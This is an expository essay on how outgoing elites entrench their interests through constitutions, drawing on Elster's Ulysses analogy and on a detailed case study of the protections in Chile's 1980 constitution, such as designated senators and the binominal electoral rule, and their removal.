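# How outgoing elites entrench their interests through constitutional design

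## Binding oneself and binding others through a constitution

A constitution lays down who governs, how they get into office and what they may not do there. In nearly every country it is also harder to change than an ordinary law. An old and rather flattering explanation is that a people knows it will sometimes be angry or frightened, so it ties its own hands while it is calm. *Ulysses Rebound*, a philosophy dissertation (Rothwell, 2025), collects several versions of this explanation. John Potter Stockton, a United States senator, described constitutions as "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". The economist Friedrich Hayek used the image of Peter sober binding Peter drunk.

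The people who write a constitution are often not the ones it binds, contrary to what the self-binding explanation assumes. A general negotiating his way out of office, or a party that expects to lose the next election, can write rules that will mainly constrain whoever governs next. Such rules may be worded exactly like rules adopted in honest self-restraint, which makes them easy to defend in public and hard to judge afterwards.

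An outgoing elite is a group that holds power and expects to lose all or part of it, whether or not it has left office. Self-binding, or precommitment, means deliberately restricting one's own later choices. Binding successors means restricting the choices of those who hold power next, while leaving oneself mostly free.

### Ulysses at the mast

The standard example of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear the song and survive. He tells his crew to plug their ears, tie him to the mast, and ignore any order to release him until the ship is out of range. The plan works because Ulysses can predict what he will want later and prevent himself in advance from getting it.

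In the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Jon Elster quotes Spinoza, who compared kings with Ulysses. In Spinoza's example, a king tells his judges to apply the law to everyone, including himself. If he later commands something unlawful and they refuse, they are still obeying him, because they are doing what he originally intended. Spinoza's king is a fair match for Ulysses because the man who gives the order is the same man it later constrains.

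Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, had made the comparison famous among political scientists with an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). That book was mostly about individuals. He wanted to describe people who know they are weak and achieve indirectly what a stronger person would achieve by simply deciding. On his account, a person binds himself when he acts now to make a later decision more likely by setting off some process in the outside world, so a firm resolution is not enough. A smoker binds himself by throwing out his cigarettes, but not by accidentally leaving them at home.

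Elster made the political claim almost in passing, in what Rothwell puts at no more than a paragraph. He argued that voters who decided everything directly, or who could recall their representatives at any moment, would produce zig-zag policies and constant second thoughts. He suggested that one could therefore read periodic elections as the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. Even in 1979 he had reservations, describing in the same book a paradox in which each generation wants to bind its successors and to be free of its predecessors. He concluded that no generation had a legitimate right to bind the next.

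### Elster's change of mind

By 2000, Elster had withdrawn most of the political analogy. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the change to a comment on his earlier book by the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had been his mentor: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks the remark is too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that people who write constitutions mainly restrain themselves. He also points out that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears as well as tying himself to the mast, a detail Elster had made little of before.

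Elster's plainest example, in *Ulises revisitado*, an essay he presents as self-criticism, comes from revolutionary France. He recounts how Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles in July 1789, while an assembly there was writing a constitution, and in September ordered a regiment in Flanders to march on Paris. The assembly prevailed, and with those events in mind it included a rule in the constitution of 1791 that forbade the king, as the executive, to bring any regiment within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature asked for it or agreed. The assembly was binding the king rather than itself, and he had no part in the decision. As Elster points out, the constitution gave the king a veto, but he could not veto the constitution itself.

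Elster argues that an assembly may be binding others even when it limits legislatures, its own kind of body, rather than a rival power. Suppose framers vote by simple majority that legislation must respect certain property rights unless a two-thirds vote lifts the protection. The majority may be binding the minority that voted against it. Where few people have the vote, the majority may also represent a small part of the population and be guarding its property against the poorer voters whom a wider suffrage will bring in. Even where everyone votes, framers can act like an outgoing elite, with no king or army involved. If 51% of them favour the property clause but fear that theirs will soon be the minority view, they can use their majority now to write a rule that takes 67% to undo.

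The difference between a person and a polity that matters most here is who is in charge. A person may be divided against himself, but some part of him can usually plan ahead and restrain the rest. Elster wrote in *Ulysses Unbound* that a society has "neither an ego nor an id". It consists of many people and groups, and no group has a built-in right to speak for everyone's long-term interest. Educated elites used to assume that they had this right and that their task was to restrain the passions of the majority. Elster regards present-day claims of this kind as usually opportunistic and hypocritical. Pelc (2026), in a magazine essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The two are the same man in the poem, but in a country they may belong to rival parties, each sure that its own Ulysses is the calm one.

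A person can also bind himself by giving someone else power over him. Elster borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling: a clinic in Denver invited cocaine addicts to write self-incriminating letters, leave them with the clinic and submit to random tests. One doctor wrote to the state medical board, confessing his drug use and asking the board to revoke his licence. If a test found cocaine, the clinic would post the letter. The arrangement binds the doctor because he does not control the clinic. A society has almost no outside enforcer of this kind, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The judges and officials who guard a constitution belong to the society it is meant to restrain.

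Ulysses made it impossible for himself to steer toward the Sirens, but constitutions usually only make change difficult. Even when a clause forbids its own amendment, people can still act outside the constitution, and tight restraints can make that more tempting. Alexis de Tocqueville, who sat on the committee that drafted the French constitution of 1848, thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government eternal.

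Framers may well guard against a sudden panic, because they are calm when they write, but they are much less likely to guard against a hatred or an interest that they hold all the time. Elster's example is Bulgaria's 1991 constitution. Hostility toward Turks made strong protection for ethnic minorities desirable, but most of the assembly shared that hostility, and the constitution gave minorities the weakest protection of any new East European constitution. Even that protection owed a good deal to pressure from the Council of Europe.

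Elster still thinks self-binding is possible in politics, but he separates a rule's effects from the reasons people adopted it. A two-thirds requirement, for example, may stabilize a country even if its drafters had other aims. He says his own mistake in 1979 was to infer the reason from the effect. Elections may check voters' impulses, but in his view no electorate set them up for that purpose, and politicians' motives probably explain more. He gives two examples of true self-binding. In 1992 the Czech parliament barred the government, which came from the same parliamentary majority, from running the central bank, and the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90 created a court with power to strike down parliament's laws. The Hungarian example is less certain than he suggests, because whether the members bound themselves depends on how many of them expected to be in the majority once the court began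 work.

Others have defended the analogy by redefining commitment. Rothwell argues that Elster and his critics both wrongly assume that a commitment counts only if the person bound by it chose it. People have plenty of commitments they never chose, she says, and a constitution can commit the living in the same way. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds, by contrast, that one generation's precommitments cannot count as the next one's. Rothwell may be right about what "commitment" means, but her argument does not address Seip's suspicion about motives, which concerned who wrote the restriction and whose plans it was meant to block.

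### Entrenchment and the blocking minority

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. A rule that sets a high voting threshold isn't necessarily entrenched, as Elster shows with a case from post-communist Poland. Parliament could overturn the constitutional court's decisions, and the statute on the court required a two-thirds vote to do so. But a simple majority could amend the statute, so it could lower the threshold and then override the court. Elster therefore calls the two-thirds requirement essentially fictitious. A threshold holds only if it is itself protected, normally by the constitution's amendment procedure.

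Constitutions obstruct amendment in a few ways. Some slow it down, as in Norway, where one parliament must propose an amendment and a later one must adopt it. Others require a referendum or, in a federation, the consent of the states. A few put certain clauses beyond amendment entirely. The most common obstacle is probably the supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority, such as three fifths or two thirds of the votes, to pass or change a law. For an outgoing elite, delay is a much weaker tool than a supermajority. Opponents who keep winning elections can outlast a delay, but a supermajority rule has no end date and gives the losers a veto for as long as they hold enough seats.

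A blocking minority is the smallest group of votes that can stop a change. Where a change needs *T* votes out of *N*, the blocking minority is *N* − *T* + 1. In a chamber of 100 members in which everyone votes, a two-thirds rule requires 67 votes to pass a change, so 34 can block it. A simple majority rule requires 51, so it takes 50 to block. Under the two-thirds rule, a party that falls from 51 seats to 34 can no longer pass anything alone, but it can still prevent the repeal of what it passed before. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a minority of citizens should have the power to prevent amendments to the American constitution at all.

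Elster notes that constituent assemblies usually adopt a constitution by simple majority, even when the text requires a much larger majority for any later change. With 100 members voting, a clause adopted with 51 votes can therefore take 67 to remove.

Supermajorities are one device among several, and outgoing elites tend to combine them:

- Electoral rules can turn a minority of the votes into nearly half the seats.
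- Appointed legislators hold seats that no voter gave them and no voter can take away.
- Special majorities let the losing side keep its laws in force with a third or two fifths of the chamber.
- Court design, meaning who picks the judges, how long they serve and which laws they can strike down, can leave sympathetic judges in place for years after the government that chose them has gone.
- Immunities protect members of the old government from prosecution for what they did in office.
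- Military autonomy keeps the budget, promotions and command of the armed forces away from elected ministers.

Chile's military government used most of these together, in its constitution of 1980 and the laws that went with it.

### The same clause under two expectations

An invented country is adopting a constitution through a 100-member assembly that decides by simple majority. A party with 55 seats adds a clause that lets parliament raise the land tax only with 67 votes out of 100. Changing the clause also takes 67 votes.

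Suppose first that the party expects to win 55 seats again at the coming election. As the government, it will want that tax in some bad year, and it will then need 12 votes from its opponents. The party has knowingly constrained itself, perhaps for a sensible reason, such as persuading farmers that investment in their land is safe. Elster describes rulers who could have used a clause like this. When China freed its farmers in the 1980s, many of them spent their profits on luxuries instead of reinvesting them in the land, because they could not tell how long the policy would last. The leaders may well have wanted to promise not to interfere, but because they held all the power, they could not make the promise believable.

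Now suppose that the polls give the party 38 seats. The clause will hardly constrain it, since somebody else will be setting the taxes. Its opponents can win 62 seats, a landslide, and still be five votes short. The party can defend the same wording with the same speeches about a nation wisely guarding itself against rash taxation, but it is now binding its successors rather than itself, as it was in the first case.

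The text of a clause can't show whether its drafters were binding themselves or others. That depends on whether they expected to hold power, and the useful evidence for this is outside the text, such as polls, a lost referendum or a negotiated handover date. Many cases fall in between, where a party gives itself even odds of winning and will be bound by its own rule about half the time. Expectations also turn out wrong, and a party that entrenched a rule against its opponents may find itself governing under it.

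Elster considers delaying a constitution's entry into force until, say, ten years after its adoption. Its drafters could then hardly know whom it would help, so partisan motives would influence them much less. He calls the idea utopian. Countries tend to write constitutions in a crisis, when they cannot wait.

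## Chile's 1980 constitution: the protections and whom they bound

Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the country's elected socialist president, on 11 September 1973 and governed for the next sixteen and a half years. Power belonged to a junta of the heads of the army, navy, air force and Carabineros, the national police. General Augusto Pinochet, who commanded the army, became president in December 1974. By then the junta had dissolved Congress, suspended the political parties and claimed the power to make and change the constitution. Within two weeks of the coup, it set a committee of lawyers to work on a new constitution.

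### From Chacarillas to the plebiscite of 1980

The committee met 417 times in five years. Its most influential member was Jaime Guzmán, a professor of constitutional law at the Catholic University in Santiago and the regime's leading ideologue. In a conversation published posthumously in *El miedo y otros escritos* (Guzmán 2022), he called the work extraordinarily exciting. He said it meant treating the country's entire institutional order as something that could be "rectified, modified or built" on different terms.

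In July 1977 Pinochet announced the Chacarillas plan, which promised what he called a protected democracy. Pastor's *Origins of the Chilean Binominal Election System* (2004) describes the order that followed: a strong president, a Congress with restricted powers, and several bodies through which the military would keep its influence under a civilian government. Chileans would vote again, but the people they elected would find it very hard to undo what the military had done. According to Jouineau's *La Constitución chilena de 1980* (2001), Guzmán guided the government in drawing up the Chacarillas timetable and helped write the guidelines that the government sent in November 1977 to the committee on which he himself sat.

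The committee delivered its draft in August 1978. Pinochet passed it to the Council of State, an advisory body chaired by a former conservative president, Jorge Alessandri, which spent most of two years revising it. The Council wanted more senators for the most populous regions, including six for Santiago. Pinochet and his advisers found its version too liberal, especially on how soon elections should return, and rewrote it. Alessandri resigned in disgust. The final text gave every region two senators, regardless of population.

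Pinochet announced the new constitution in August 1980 and called a plebiscite for 11 September, the anniversary of the coup. Montes and Vial (2005) report in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* that there was no register of voters, and that the regime had banned all parties, censored the press, and appointed everyone who ran the polling stations and counted the ballots. The official result was 67% in favour and 30% against.

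Montes and Vial give four reasons why the junta wanted a constitution when it already had complete control of the country. The officers and their civilian allies believed they had a mission to protect Chile from Marxism and to secure private property, and force alone would not do that permanently. They also wanted a popular vote that they could present as support for the government. Chile had a strongly legalistic culture, and even the regime's supporters were asking for a proper legal basis. Finally, foreign pressure was growing over the regime's killings, including the car bombing in Washington in which its secret police murdered Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean foreign minister.

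Chile's military government wrote these protections into the 1980 constitution when it had little reason to expect to lose power soon. The economy was growing, repression had neutralized the opposition, and the timetable gave Pinochet eight years as president, with the prospect of eight more if voters approved the military's candidate in a plebiscite at the end of the first term. The drafters were an outgoing elite only in the sense that they had scheduled an eventual return to elections and feared who might win them. Barros discusses these clauses in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* under the heading "Binding the Future out of Fear of the Past." The past the drafters feared was Allende's government and the decades of state intervention in the economy before it.

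The constitution took effect in March 1981. Until March 1990, transitional articles kept Pinochet as president and the junta as the legislature. The permanent articles, which contained most of the protections, applied in full only after that.

### The Security Council and the offices it filled

Much of the system depended on the National Security Council. The permanent text, in Editorial Jurídica de Chile's *Constitución Política de la República de Chile* (1980), gave the Council seven voting members: the president of the republic, the presidents of the Senate and the Supreme Court, the three commanders-in-chief and the head of the Carabineros. Uniformed officers therefore held four of the seven votes. Any two members could ask for a meeting and four made a quorum, so the officers could convene the Council and hold a valid session without any civilians.

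The Council could formally tell any authority that an act or event gravely threatened the institutional order or could endanger national security. This opinion was not binding, but an elected government would have hesitated to ignore one from the heads of all the armed services. The Council had firmer powers over appointments and dismissals. It chose four senators and two of the seven members of the Constitutional Tribunal, and the president needed its agreement to dismiss a military commander.

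Under article 93, the president chose each commander-in-chief, and the head of the Carabineros, from the five most senior generals or admirals of the service, for a term of four years. During that term he could remove a commander only in special cases and with the Council's consent. A president who wanted to dismiss the head of the army therefore had to persuade a body in which that commander and the other three service chiefs held most of the votes.

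Nine senators were appointed. The Security Council picked four, one former head of each armed service and one of the Carabineros. The Supreme Court picked three, two of its own former judges and a former comptroller general (the official who checks the legality of government decrees). The president picked a former university rector and a former minister. All nine served eight-year terms that ended together, so whoever controlled the appointing institutions at that point could choose the whole group for two elected congresses. Pastor writes that Pinochet selected the first group to give the right-wing parties a majority, whereas defenders of the arrangement said that appointed senators would bring a neutral and mature voice to the chamber because they had no voters to please.

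Former presidents who had served six years without a break became senators for life. This apparently neutral condition fitted only Pinochet for the foreseeable future. Patricio Aylwin, the Christian Democrat elected president in 1989, had a four-year term and so never qualified. Pinochet took his seat in March 1998. Article 58 also gave senators a kind of immunity, since nobody could prosecute or detain them without an appeal court's permission unless they were caught in the act.

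The Constitutional Tribunal was a court separate from the ordinary judiciary. Its seven members served eight-year terms, and no one could dismiss them. The Supreme Court elected three from its own judges, the Security Council chose two, and the president and the Senate chose one each. The elected branches therefore chose two of the seven, and the Senate, which chose one of those two, was itself partly appointed. No one could appeal the Tribunal's decisions.

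The Constitutional Tribunal's most important task was to review certain laws before they took effect. It had to examine every organic law, and it examined any other bill if the president, either chamber or a quarter of the members of either chamber asked. The 1980 text provided for 26 elected and nine designated senators. Nine senators made up the required quarter, so the designated members could send any bill to the Tribunal without the help of an elected colleague. Under the same text, if the Tribunal found a motion manifestly unconstitutional, the legislators who proposed it and the chairman who let it come to a vote lost their seats and could hold no public post for two years. The Tribunal could also outlaw parties that it judged totalitarian or devoted to class struggle, a power plainly aimed at the Marxist left.

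Organic laws filled in what the constitution left open on subjects it listed, among them elections, the courts, the central bank and the Tribunal itself. Under article 63, passing, changing or repealing one took the votes of three fifths of all the deputies and senators in office. The junta was the whole legislature until 1990, so it could by itself pass organic laws, including the election law. An elected Congress would need a supermajority in both chambers to repeal that law. The constituent assemblies that Elster describes also make repeal harder than adoption, but their members are elected.

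Before any elected politician took office under these rules, the junta and the opposition negotiated amendments that changed several of the numbers, and voters approved them in July 1989. The middle column below follows the text printed by Editorial Jurídica de Chile, and the right-hand column follows Pastor.

| Device | Text of 1980 | In force in March 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 26 elected, 9 designated | 38 elected, 9 designated |
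| Organic laws | three fifths of all members | four sevenths of all members |
| National Security Council | 7 votes, 4 of them military | 8 votes, 4 of them military |
| Constitutional Tribunal | 7 members, 2 chosen by the president and the Senate | the same |
| Removing a commander | only with the Council's consent | the same |
| Rule for filling elected seats | left to an organic law | two-seat districts |

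The designated senators' share of the Senate fell from about 26% originally (Pastor says a third, but they held nine of 35 seats) to 19% by 1990. The opposition also obtained an eighth seat on the Security Council, for the comptroller general. The officers could no longer pass a decision alone, but their four votes out of eight could still deny anyone else a majority, which was enough to protect a commander who wanted to keep his job.

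In 1990, amending the constitution required the approval of the president and three fifths of all members of each chamber. For certain subjects, including constitutional rights, the armed forces, the Tribunal and the Security Council, the threshold was two thirds. Pastor rightly remarks that these thresholds are not especially demanding by the standards of European and North American democracies. They were so hard to reach in Chile because of how the seats were filled.

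### Why the second list wins a seat

The constitution gave each region two elected senators but did not set the rule for turning votes into seats. That rule was the binominal system, under which every district elected two members, in both chambers. Each party or coalition ran a list of up to two candidates, and each voter chose one candidate. The list with the most votes won the first seat. The second seat went to the runner-up list, unless the first list had more than twice its votes and so won both. Within a list, the candidate with more votes was seated first.

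If *A* is the leading list's vote and *B* the second list's, the leading list takes both seats only when half of *A*, its vote divided between two candidates, is larger than *B*. This means *A* > 2*B*. With only two lists in the race, *A* and *B* add up to 100%, so the condition becomes *A* > 66.7%. A coalition with 34% of the vote and one with 66% get a seat each, and the larger one gains no seats by increasing its share from half the vote to two thirds.

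Votes for small lists slightly lower the share that the leading list needs to win both seats. If small lists take 10%, the two main lists share 90%, and the leading list needs more than 60%.

The December 1989 Senate election in western Santiago, a district that contained many of the capital's poorest neighbourhoods, is an example of how the rule worked. The Concertación, the centre-left coalition that had opposed Pinochet, ran Andrés Zaldívar, the president of the Christian Democrats, and Ricardo Lagos, a socialist famous for pointing his finger at the camera and denouncing Pinochet on national television. None of the hard right's best-known politicians wanted to run against them. Jaime Guzmán agreed to run a few days before the deadline.

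| Candidate | List | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Andrés Zaldívar | Concertación | 408,227 |
| Ricardo Lagos | Concertación | 399,721 |
| Jaime Guzmán | right-wing coalition | 224,396 |
| Miguel Otero | right-wing coalition | 199,856 |

The Concertación list won 807,948 votes and the right's list 424,252. To take both seats, the Concertación had to pass twice the right's total, or 848,504 votes, and it fell 40,556 short. (Pastor gives the gap as a little over 35,000, which does not match his own totals.) Each list therefore took one seat. Zaldívar won the first and Guzmán the second, although Lagos had received 175,325 more votes than Guzmán. The right won half of the district's senators with 32.5% of the vote.

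Pastor shows that this system dates from 1984, although many observers assumed that the regime invented it in a panic after Pinochet lost the plebiscite of October 1988. Arturo Marín, whom Pastor interviewed, was a lawyer serving as secretary to a government subcommittee on the electoral law, and he first proposed the system at the subcommittee's first meeting. He had ruled out single-member districts because they would probably give the opposition every seat in the first free election. He brought projections of the balance of power in a future Congress. At a university conference in January 1986, he publicly conceded that even under his system the left might win enough seats in 1989 to destroy the "pillars of the regime".

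Marín also made a public-spirited argument. Proportional representation, he said, had confused voters with too many parties and let the Christian Democrats pass for moderates. His example was a retired grandmother who valued her right to her small house. She voted for a Christian Democrat because he seemed Catholic and centrist, and she got expropriations and price controls. Marín argued that with only two seats to fill, parties would have to compete for the centre. Political scientists who later modelled the system formally concluded the opposite, that it gives candidates reasons to move away from the middle voter. The grandmother example also shows an attitude that Elster distrusts in elites, the claim to know a voter's real interests better than she does.

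Marín's two-seat plan was controversial even inside the regime. Two members of the commission that had to approve it led a revolt in favour of proportional representation. Guzmán and the chairman strongly defended the plan, and the commission narrowly approved it. But in mid-1988 Pinochet sent the junta a different scheme, which would have under-represented Santiago even more severely. After his defeat, his new interior minister persuaded him to return to Marín's plan.

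The timing of the electoral law mattered more for the district map than for the electoral formula. About 55% of voters had rejected Pinochet in the plebiscite and 43% had supported him, and the government had the results for every precinct when it hired technicians to redraw the districts. The twenty least populated districts got 40 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, while the seven most populated, with roughly the same total population, got 14. The junta approved the law on 26 May 1989, less than seven months before the election.

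### How the elected majority became a minority

The Senate that met in March 1990 had 38 elected members from 19 two-seat districts and the nine designated senators, so a majority was 24 if all 47 voted. According to Pastor, the Concertación won most of the elected seats, but the designated senators gave the right a majority of the chamber. This implies that the Concertación won between 20 and 23 elected seats. With 22, for example, it would have led the elected opposition by 22 to 16, but trailed by 22 to 25 if all nine designated senators sided with the right.

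The two-seat districts and the designated senators constrained the Concertación more together than either could have alone. Suppose only the two large coalitions win seats. The Concertación then gets one seat in each of the 19 districts and a second seat wherever it wins by more than two to one. If all nine designated senators vote against it, it needs 24 elected seats for a bare majority, so it must win by that margin in five districts. To meet the higher thresholds, it must do so in many more.

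| Decision, with all 47 senators voting | Votes needed | Districts to win by more than two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 24 | 5 of 19 |
| Organic law | 27 | 8 of 19 |
| Most constitutional amendments | 29 | 10 of 19 |
| Amendments on rights, the armed forces, the Tribunal or the Council | 32 | 13 of 19 |

The ratio in the 1988 plebiscite was about 1.3 to one, and Pastor notes that it was much the same across most of the country. An alliance with a comfortable national majority was therefore far from able to rewrite the clauses that protected the military. The other side needed 16 senators to stop a two-thirds vote, and it had nine before anyone voted.

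The original text would have been worse for reformers. In a Senate of 35, with two seats for each of thirteen regions, a bare majority was 18, so reformers would have needed landslides in five of thirteen regions instead of five of nineteen districts. The elected seats added in 1989 were a real concession, but too few to change who controlled the chamber.

Simulations by the political scientist Patricio Navia, cited by Pastor, suggest that the two-seat rule mattered more than the designated senators. With the same votes and the same map but one senator per district, the Concertación would have won all 19 elected seats. Even with nine designated senators in the chamber, it would have held 19 of 28 seats, just over the two thirds needed in the Senate to amend the best-protected articles.

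The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, reports that the Concertación received the most votes in every national election from the return to democracy until 2000 but never controlled the Senate. The point about Senate control depends on the designated senators voting as a group, which the constitution did not require. In practice most of them supported the right, as could be expected given who had chosen them.

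### Barros and the junta's minutes

Barros thinks the usual account of the constitution is incomplete. Most scholars had described the regime as one man's dictatorship and the constitution as a way to keep Pinochet in power and then constrain the democrats who followed. Barros held roughly that view when he began his research, but gave it up after reading records of the commanders' discussions.

The junta met in secret, but it recorded its sessions and had them transcribed. When Barros asked about these minutes in interviews in 1992 and 1993, he usually got evasive answers. Then a retired official who kept a full set at home lent him the volumes over three months. The text matched the extracts Barros had already seen at the Constitutional Tribunal, and Chile's congressional library later opened its own copy to scholars. The minutes are unusually good evidence of the motives behind a constitution,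 because the commanders were talking to each other and had little reason to perform for the public. However, they cover only formal meetings and can't show what the commanders arranged elsewhere.

Barros starts from a problem he traces to Thomas Hobbes and Jean Bodin. A dictator seems unable to bind himself, because anyone who can make a rule can also unmake or ignore it. Barros accepts this reasoning for a single ruler but denies that it holds for several rulers who each have a veto, which is the situation he finds in Chile. The army, navy and air force were historically separate services, and no commander wanted to take orders from another. In 1974 and 1975 the junta adopted rules that partly separated the executive from the legislature and required unanimity to pass laws. Pinochet got the presidency but not control of legislation.

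The junta had four members, and all four had to agree to change a rule. A rule that restrained Pinochet therefore stayed in force as long as one other commander wanted to keep it. Such rules bound the junta because no member could repeal them alone and the members did not all want the same thing.

Barros reads the 1980 constitution as the settlement of a fight between Pinochet and the other commanders. Pinochet had again tried to take both executive and legislative power for himself, and the commanders of the navy and the air force successfully defended the junta as a body, so the transitional articles left the regime's organization almost exactly as it was. On Barros's account, the other commanders secured their own places and a fixed date for putting the question of who should rule to the voters. Opponents at the time saw only that Pinochet would stay for eight more years.

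The settlement created a Constitutional Tribunal whose rulings bound the junta. The Tribunal reviewed every organic law before it took effect, including those the junta was writing to prepare for elections. In 1985 it ruled against the junta on the rules for the coming plebiscite. The constitution's permanent text placed plebiscites under an independent electoral court, and the Tribunal held that this court had to be operating in time for the 1988 vote. Barros covers these years in his chapter "Even Custom Shoes Bind".

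In the plebiscite of 5 October 1988, Chileans voted yes or no to eight more years of Pinochet. Unlike in 1980, there was a voter register, which the government had opened in February 1987 to replace the one the military burned in 1973. The opposition campaigned hard to get people onto it, and the ACE Project puts registration at 92% of those eligible. Pinochet lost, and the timetable in his own constitution led to open elections for president and Congress the following year. Barros argues that the institutions of 1980 prevented the dictatorship from deciding the outcome by itself. An independent court supervised the vote and the junta's decisions had to be unanimous, so Pinochet could not simply announce a different result and legislate around the real one.

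### How far the self-binding reached

Barros is more convincing about the transitional years. The junta's rules led to a result that Pinochet, at least, did not want, and the result stood. If the constitution was only ever his instrument, it is hard to explain why he lost the presidency under it. Montes and Vial draw a hopeful lesson from this. They argue that rulers who start to operate through deadlines and legal procedures find it harder and harder to break free of them, and that a determined opposition can use even very restricted rights.

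It is less clear that "self-binding" is the right term. The junta as a body restricted its own later choices, which fits the definition, but relations among its members were closer to Seip's remark that in politics people try to bind others. The admiral and the air force general were restraining Pinochet, who accepted limits in return for the presidency. Unlike Ulysses, none of them needed to be guarding against his own future weakness. A plural dictatorship can therefore bind itself largely because its members want to bind one another. The risk may also have looked small, since in 1980 the regime had just reported a 67% vote in its favour and probably did not fear a second plebiscite eight years away.

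The bigger limit on the argument is that the constitution had two parts. The transitional articles governed the junta from 1981 to 1990, while the permanent articles mostly governed whoever came next. The junta members' vetoes over one another ended when the junta ceased to exist in March 1990, but the designated senators, special majorities and Security Council remained and restrained Aylwin. Evidence that the commanders sincerely limited themselves for nine years therefore does not show that they wrote the permanent articles with the same intent.

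Two parts of the permanent text also constrained the junta, however. These were the Constitutional Tribunal and the article that put plebiscites under an electoral court, which were already operating, or had to be, during the transitional period. The junta meant the Tribunal to constrain its successors, but if it had postponed the Tribunal to 1990 along with the elected Congress, there would have been no ruling in 1985.

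The other permanent articles can also be read more favourably, at least as they stood in 1980. The drafters did not know who would be president in the 1990s, and the timetable made Pinochet the obvious guess. If he had won in 1988, he would have governed until 1997 under the permanent text, with a Congress, a Tribunal and commanders he could not easily dismiss. The navy and the air force had good reason to want that last protection. In the late 1970s Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander, had clashed with Pinochet over how long military rule should last, and the quarrel ended with Leigh's departure. The remaining commanders may have wanted protection from the president for reasons unrelated to the left.

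This reading does not fit what happened after the plebiscite. By the end of 1988 the government knew that it had lost and by how much in each precinct. It used those figures to redraw the districts, and Pinochet chose senators to supply the votes that the right was not going to win. The two-seat law is the clearest case, because Marín had been planning for an opposition victory since 1984 and the junta enacted his formula when that victory was only months away.

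Article 93, which restricted the president's power to dismiss military commanders, was essentially the same in 1990 as in 1980. While Pinochet was president, it could have protected an admiral from him. After he handed the presidency to Patricio Aylwin on 11 March 1990, it protected Pinochet himself, who remained commander of the army. Aylwin hinted that he should resign but had no power to make him.

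## How Chile's protections were removed, 1989 to the present

Chile's military government gave up its first protections while it was still in office. Barely ten days after Pinochet lost the plebiscite of October 1988, the Concertación called for the constitution to be changed before an elected government took over. It got some of the changes within a year. The rest took until 2023, and the right-wing parties that had supported the regime helped decide nearly every one.

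### The bargain of 1989

Pinochet at first wanted no changes to the constitution. According to Montes and Vial, he knew that officers involved in killings and torture would need protection from prosecution, and he counted on the constitution to help provide it. But two members of the junta, the heads of the air force and the Carabineros, were open to reform, as were the younger leaders of National Renewal, the more moderate of the two main right-wing parties. These politicians would soon have to win votes, and they thought a very authoritarian constitution would make conservative causes harder to defend.

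National Renewal and the Concertación set up a commission of ten experts. In April 1989 it proposed abolishing the designated senators, electing Congress by proportional representation and giving civilians a majority on the National Security Council. The government's list of reforms left the Senate unchanged. Patricio Aylwin, soon to be the Concertación's presidential candidate, rejected the list, and the government broke off the talks. National Renewal then suggested adding elected senators to dilute the designated ones, and the Concertación accepted the resulting package on 30 May.

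| Demand of October 1988 | Result in July 1989 |
|---|---|
| Fully elected Congress | 12 more elected senators, but the nine designated ones stayed |
| End of article 8, the ban on Marxist parties | Repealed |
| More civilians on the Security Council | One more, making four civilians and four officers |
| Power to dismiss military commanders | Refused |
| Easier amendment | No second Congress needed, but two thirds instead of three fifths for key chapters |

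Voters approved the package of 54 changes on 30 July with 85.7% of the vote, according to Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989*.

The change in the last row was a more even trade than it looks. The 1980 text required two successive Congresses to approve any change to the best-protected chapters, but the drafters had failed to apply this rule to the chapter on amendment itself. A later Congress could therefore have rewritten that chapter with three fifths of the votes, then used an easier procedure to change everything else, much as Poland's parliament could have done with the statute in Elster's example. The 1989 package abolished the requirement of a second Congress, but it also closed this gap by putting the amendment chapter under the two-thirds rule.

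The armed forces also gained from the reforms, which put the rules on military promotions and careers into an organic law that an elected Congress could change only with four sevenths of its members. In *You Win Some, You Lose Some* (2018), Claudia Heiss and Patricio Navia therefore describe the reforms as a trade in which the military gave up parts of its protected democracy and gained more autonomy. They argue that the opposition could accept or reject the government's proposals but not modify them. That seems slightly too strong, since Aylwin's refusal in April led to a better offer in May.

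It is unclear whether the Concertación could have got more. Uggla (2005), in *"For a Few Senators More"?*, finds that different results were possible because the outcome depended on how each side judged the other's strength, as well as heavily on the existing constitution. Montes and Vial think Pinochet probably lacked the support to stop the transition, though nobody could be sure of that in 1989. They add that the Concertación's leaders also held back because they wanted to keep the economy growing and feared demands for higher wages and social spending that they could not meet, so having an opposition Senate to blame for the delay was "not so bad" from their point of view.

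### What the designated senators did

The Concertación won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in December 1989. That figure follows from the political scientist John Londregan's chapter *Legislative Institutions in the Constitution of 1980* (2000), which puts the opposition's share at about 42%, or 16 seats. The designated senators still left the Concertación in a minority in the Senate. It held the presidency and the lower house, so the passage of its bills depended on the Senate.

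Londregan wanted to know how far this arrangement froze policy. According to Fernández's (2003) review of *Legislative Institutions and Ideology in Chile*, Londregan used recorded votes from 1990 to 1994 in three Senate committees (labour, education, and constitution and justice). He argued that senators were more likely to vote according to their own views in committee than on the Senate floor, where party deals, government pressure and press attention influence them. He used patterns of who voted with whom to estimate each senator's position on a left–right scale.

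In the standard model of such a legislature, a president proposes a bill and the median senator, whose vote decides it, compares it with the existing law. If the existing law already suits him, he rejects every proposal to change it, so the military's policies should have lasted as long as its Senate majority did. Londregan added that bills also differ in what he calls valence, meaning qualities that everyone values whatever their politics, such as clear wording or less wasted money in the school system.

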